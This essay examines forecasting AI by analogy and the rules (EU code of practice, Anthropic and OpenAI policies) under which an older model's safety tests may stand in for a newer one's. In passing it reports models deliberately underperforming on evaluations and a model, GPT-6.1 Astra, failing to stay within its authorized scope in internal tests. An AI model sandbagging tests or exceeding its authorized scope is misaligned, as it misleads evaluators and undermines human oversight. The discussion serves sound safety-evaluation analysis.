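Yudkowsky answered that many different patterns fit two past transitions equally well. He also pointed to a causal difference. Farming and industry changed how people lived and worked but left the human brain as it was, whereas an AI that designs better AI improves the system that does the inventing. He thought this could let one project move far ahead of everyone else. Hanson replied that forecasters should trust a theory about the distant future only if it has been tested successfully on familiar cases, and that no one had tested Yudkowsky's theory of self-improvement in that way.

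Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for tasks such as estimating how long a software project will take. His dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* mocks its use beyond such tasks. Its character Plato argues that life must come from death because waking comes from sleep. When his companion objects that these are different things, Plato replies that the outside view predicts better than the inside view, so pointing out differences is only a way to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. That reply would defend any analogy, however weak.

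Yudkowsky also distinguished surface analogies from shared causes. He criticized researchers who expected artificial neural networks to become intelligent because brains are also made of neurons. That likeness alone was a poor argument, but neural networks later produced most of the progress in AI, so a weak analogy can still have a true conclusion. Hanson thought machine intelligence would most likely come from copying human brains in software, so neither man's preferred method led him to expect today's language models.

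### Reference class tennis

Critics of the outside view use the term "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side can keep proposing reference classes that favor its view. For example, one person puts AI in the class of new technologies, which usually take decades to change the economy, and the other puts it in the class of growth transitions, which were much more dramatic. The reference class problem is worse here because both sides already know which answer they want.

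Past predictions about AI are a third popular class of analogue, and skeptics cite them as a record of false alarms. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found that the record depends on who made the predictions. In a collection of public statements, all six predictions from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away. But the median answer in an early survey of 63 researchers was 50 years.

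Judging past forecasters by their known failures also creates a selection effect. So far, only forecasters who named early dates can have missed them, so this approach leaves out those who named later dates and may still be right.

### Yudkowsky's test

Yudkowsky proposed that a reference class is a poor guide if the target differs from its members more than they differ from one another. This test could settle some of these arguments. A new film usually passes it, since the film differs from earlier films about as much as they differ from each other.

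Electricity, steam power and computers belong to a class of technologies that changed whole economies. They do very different things, but people made nearly all the decisions about how to improve them. If AI systems come to do most AI research themselves, AI will differ from the whole class on a feature that affects how fast its capabilities grow, so the class won't work for forecasting those capabilities.

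The test would have given a useful warning about nuclear weapons. The older explosives differed in power by a factor of about four, while the first nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful as the strongest of them. A physicist who understood nuclear fission could have known before 1945 that the new bomb did not belong in the same class. If nuclear weapons are instead the precedent for AI, the test gives no result, because a single case has no differences among members to compare with.

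Whether earlier AI systems are useful analogues depends on which ones the forecaster chooses. Chess programs and image classifiers each did one kind of task, so they are much narrower than a language model that can write, program and solve mathematics problems. The next frontier language model, however, may differ from recent ones only about as much as they differ from one another. Even then, a forecaster has to know which differences matter. Before 2024, it was not obvious that forecasters should check whether a model had been trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, but models trained this way broke the earlier trend.

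Taken literally, the test also rejects classes that forecast well. Suppose three models used 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and the target will use 1,000. In powers of ten, the three models differ from one another by an average of 1.33, and the target differs from them by an average of 2. The class fails the test, although a line through the three models might predict the target accurately. The class passes if the forecaster instead compares each model with its predecessor, because every step is tenfold.

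A new case can also fail the test by chance. If a feature follows a bell curve and the class is large, about a third of new cases that belong in the class will be farther from its members, on average, than the members are from one another. The test is therefore best used only for large differences in features that clearly affect the outcome.

### Can several weak classes make a good forecast?

Defenders of the outside view can reply that no single reference class has to fit perfectly, because each captures something different about AI and a forecaster can combine them, as Davidson did.

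Suppose a forecaster using his formula gives equal initial weight to first-year chances of 1/1,000, 1/300 and 1/100. Going 64 years without success is more likely if the chance is low, so the weights shift to 40%, 35% and 26%. Averaging the corresponding chances for 2036 with these weights gives a combined forecast of 4.3%. This is better than relying on one class, because the forecaster doesn't have to know which one is right.

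But combining the classes can't correct an error they all share. If AI can speed up its own development and none of the earlier technologies could, adding more of them will make the forecast look more reliable without making it more accurate. Combining works best when the classes are weak for different reasons. For example, mathematical conjectures are a poor match for AI because solving one doesn't require a large investment in hardware, while electricity is a poor match because it didn't automate research.

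### Will AI follow the pattern of earlier technologies?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow the pattern of electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects over decades. In their view, new AI methods have to be turned into useful products, and organizations have to change how they work before those products make much difference. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that benchmark scores overstate practical ability, because real work includes many things that tests leave out.

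*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over more and more of AI research until progress becomes far faster than anything in the historical record. On this view, past technologies are a poor guide because they all depended on the number and speed of human researchers, while an AI company could run many copies of its best AI system to do research.

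METR tentatively found that AI's use in research caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. That gives this view some support, but a doubling of the pace is much smaller than the speedup *AI 2027* describes. There is also a precedent for this kind of feedback in chip design, where engineers have long used computers to design better chips, yet chips improved at a fairly steady exponential rate for decades. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the research AI can take over before people, experiments or computing power limit the pace.

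In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), writers from both camps agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until much stronger systems exist, and that strong general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They still disagree about whether such systems are likely soon. Analogies with electricity and the internet can't settle that, because no one had to forecast whether those technologies would become able to do research.

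### Why adoption is easier to forecast by analogy

Past technologies are better analogues for how quickly people and companies will adopt AI than for what it will be able to do. Adoption of AI, like that of many earlier technologies, depends on factors such as price, training, regulation and the need to reorganize work. The users are also much the same kinds of people and organizations that adopted those technologies.

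Electrification shows how long factories can take to reorganize around a new technology. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations. Their share reached half roughly two decades later. Factories gained most once their owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, instead of only replacing the steam engine.

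Market researchers routinely forecast new products in this way. A common tool is Frank Bass's diffusion model of 1969, in which

new adopters per year = (p + qF)(1 − F).

In the Bass diffusion model, p measures how readily people adopt a product on their own, and q measures how strongly existing users influence others. Before a launch, a forecaster can take p and q from similar products. In a 1990 review of 213 applications, Fareena Sultan, John Farley and Donald Lehmann found averages of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With these values, half the eventual users adopt within about 6.5 years. With the same p, this takes about 9.4 years if q is 0.2 and about 4.9 years if q is 0.6, so a threefold difference in q changes the time by less than a factor of two. p and q don't determine how many people will eventually use the product, so the forecaster has to estimate that separately.

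Even a product with unprecedented capabilities can face ordinary obstacles. In the 1970s the music company EMI launched the first CT scanner, a machine that takes cross-sectional X-ray images of the body. EMI had little experience selling medical equipment, and competitors with established sales networks overtook it. McKinsey Quarterly argues that a reference class would have helped EMI plan better. This judgement is made in hindsight, but other companies had already sold expensive machines to hospitals, so relevant precedents did exist.

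Adoption forecasts can still go wrong if the analogue differs on an important feature. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and personal computers 20% after three. A forecast based on either would have been about half the actual figure. Generative AI probably spread faster partly because people could use a chatbot for free on a device they already owned. Free online services would have been a closer analogue for chatbots, while factory electrification may be a better one for AI agents that require a company to reorganize its work.

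## When may an old model's test results stand in for a new model's?

Developers also use analogues when deciding how thoroughly to test a new model for dangerous abilities. If the new model closely resembles one they have already tested, they may rely on some of the old results. A forecaster wants to know what the new model will score, but a developer who skips a test mainly needs to know that the new model isn't more dangerous than the old one.

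The EU has a rule for this in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. The rule is in Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models. Developers must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

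### The EU's safe reference models

The drafters of the chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, call the older model a "safe reference model". It has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has completed the chapter's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
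2. The developer of the new model knows enough about the older model's design, capabilities, behavior and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Under the first condition, a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the full assessment. The second condition excludes most rivals' models, because to use another developer's model, a developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights. The chapter assumes that developers know enough about their own models. Mythos would have been a good guide to GPT-5.5's cyberattack ability, but OpenAI could hardly have used it as a reference model without Anthropic's help.

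A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

1. After identifying the new model's risks, the developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which it could cause harm.
2. On relevant light-weight benchmarks, none of its scores is higher than the reference model's by more than a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
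3. No known difference in design, capabilities, behavior or safeguards could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

The developer applies these conditions to each risk separately, so a model can count as similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

The rule combines a one-sided comparison of scores with a search for relevant differences, since a single relevant mismatch can outweigh many matches. It doesn't require a set number of matching features. Developers must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference model.

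### How strict is the comparison of scores?

A one-sided comparison is easy for a much weaker model to pass but can be surprisingly hard for an equally capable one. Suppose the old and new models are equally good and take ten benchmarks. If random errors are independent, the new model has an even chance of coming out ahead on each benchmark, and only a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming out ahead on none of them.

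The margin of error makes the rule workable, but it has to be large for a short benchmark. If two models each answer about half of 200 questions correctly and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5 points. With a margin of two standard errors, or 10 points, an equally capable model would pass all ten benchmarks 79% of the time. But a model that was really 10 points better would pass any given benchmark half the time, even though that difference is large enough to matter. With 5,000 questions, a margin of two standard errors would be only 2 points.

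A safety margin works in the opposite direction. To be about 95% sure that the new model isn't better on the 200-question test, the developer would need it to score about 8 points below the reference model. The chapter gives no number for either margin, so developers have to choose and defend their own.

### What the status saves a developer

For a model with this status, the developer doesn't need independent experts to evaluate the risk in question. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to study that risk after release, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the status covers every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates that the chapter requires for a developer's most capable models.

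This list of exemptions does not include the developer's own evaluations, and the developer's report to the AI Office must explain why each model meets its conditions. However, outsiders may never learn that a developer has used the status, because the status also removes the duty to publish a summary.

If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it skipped. During that time, other parts of the chapter still require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model if it finds the risks unacceptable.

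Small updates could also add up. Suppose each version scores 1 point higher than the last and then serves as the reference for the next. After ten versions, the model is 10 points better, although no single step looked significant. The chapter doesn't explicitly rule out such chains, but it seems to prevent them, because a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that used the exemptions has skipped parts of it.

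The Commission's page for the code mentions no amendment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. The chapter was still in use in October 2026, when the Commission published a guide to another part of it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Similarly safe models are exempt from some duties in both areas.

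### When does Anthropic reassess its models?

Anthropic once used fixed triggers to decide when a model needed a comprehensive assessment. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the October 2024 version required one after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated post-training improvements.

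The two triggers were of similar size. A fourfold increase in compute adds about 5 ECI points at the average return that Ho and colleagues measured in Meta's models, and six months of progress at the recent frontier rate adds about 7. Two of Claude Opus's minor version updates gained at least 5 points, so even a minor update could matter under this rule.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, relies more on judgement. Anthropic promises a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a discussion of the risks if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report, but the policy doesn't define "significantly". Anthropic also expects to analyze similar models together if it can justify the grouping.

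A fixed trigger is easier to check than a judgement, but it can miss important changes. For example, neither a six-month limit nor a plain count of training compute would necessarily have caught DeepSeek's quick jump from V3 to R1. Judgement can take such changes into account, but the company making the judgement also wants to release the model. Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine precisely how much distance to keep from a dangerous level of capability.

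### A model that skipped a test

In May 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster relative of GPT-5.5, which had come out 12 days earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report for the new model, calls the earlier model GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI didn't test whether Instant could help improve AI systems, because Instant was less capable than Thinking on several tests of general intelligence. OpenAI rated Instant below its "High" risk level for self-improvement.

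This is a one-sided comparison like the EU's, though OpenAI made it under its own safety framework. If the stronger model is below a danger threshold, the weaker one should be too. Thinking scored 15 points higher on the ECI, which is a large gap. But elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says that evaluations of the finished model support the same rating, and it doesn't explain how this fits with its decision to skip the tests.

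OpenAI did test Instant's cyberattack ability. The results closely matched those of an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, so OpenAI gave Instant the same "High" rating and applied cybersecurity safeguards. It ran the tests at a higher reasoning effort than the public version uses, which made it less likely to underestimate the model's ability.

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Instant |
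|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks completed | 9 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Safe responses to hard biology prompts, model alone | 89% | 81% | 48% |
| Safe responses to hard biology prompts, with automated monitors | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| Safe responses to artificial cybersecurity prompts | 97% | 98% | 100% |

Instant completed no simulated attack that GPT-5.5 Thinking failed, so the one-sided comparison held for every scenario. A comparison with GPT-5.3 Codex would have been misleading. Instant and Codex each completed 10 of the 13 attacks, but Instant completed one that Codex failed, which involved a leaked access token, and failed a basic one that Codex completed. A model passed if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so chance may explain some of these differences. Still, a new model can gain one skill, lose another, and end up with the same total score as the old model.

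More capable models weren't consistently safer. On the hardest biology prompts, Instant gave an unsafe response about half the time, compared with about a fifth for the more capable GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's monitors made up for most of this weakness, but they help only where they are running. On the cybersecurity prompts, Instant was at least as safe as the other models. These results support the EU's decision to compare models, including their safeguards, one risk at a time.

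### What can the comparison miss?

Lightweight benchmarks can miss a narrow dangerous skill because they mostly measure general capability, the factor that different tests share. Suppose differences between models in general capability correlate at 0.7 with differences in skill at a particular kind of attack, and both follow a bell curve. A new model with the same general capability as the old one would then be better at the attack half the time, and one that is a standard deviation weaker in general capability would still be better at it 16% of the time.

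The EU rule partly addresses this by requiring benchmarks relevant to the risk, but someone has to think of the skill to test first. An attack with many steps may also be too long for a lightweight test, and this kind of ability can change between two checkpoints of the same model, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview.

Saturated benchmarks are another weakness. If the reference model scores 98 out of 100, a much better successor can gain at most 2 points, which a developer might dismiss as measurement error. A low score can also mislead if the testers used a poor harness or the model deliberately underperformed. Either problem is especially dangerous in a one-sided comparison because it makes the new model look safer. The chapter therefore requires testers to use methods that reduce the risk of both.

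Similar capability doesn't guarantee similar behavior either. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (2026). OpenAI had begun releasing the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month. The two models shared a developer, a family and a main version number, and their planned releases were only weeks apart, but these matches didn't justify skipping behavior tests on the newer model.

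The EU rule might not have let GPT-6.1 Astra rely on its predecessor's test results, because the model could have failed the comparison of scores if it had scored higher on the relevant benchmarks. But the search for differences covers only those that are known or that the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect, and a change in behavior may not be known or suspected until someone tests for it. Anthropic's policy has a similar gap. It doesn't require immediate discussion of a model that behaves worse than its predecessor but is no more capable, although the next Risk Report must cover that model.

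### Why not test every version fully?

Full testing takes a lot of skilled work. Under the EU chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. That is about four weeks, more than twice the time between the releases of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant. One team testing ten minor versions in turn would need 200 business days, most of a working year. The evaluators also need rare expertise, such as a relevant PhD or several years of experience with the risk.

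Too much routine testing can make the tests worse. Anthropic originally required a new assessment every three months. It extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one forced its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. Experts who spend their time testing minor versions have less left for a much more capable new model.

This is a good argument for skipping an expensive capability test when the new model is clearly weaker than one that has passed it. It is much weaker for tests of behavior and safeguards, many of which developers can automate. OpenAI roughly followed this division with GPT-5.5 Instant, skipping the self-improvement tests but repeating the biology safety tests, which showed the drop from 81% to 48%.
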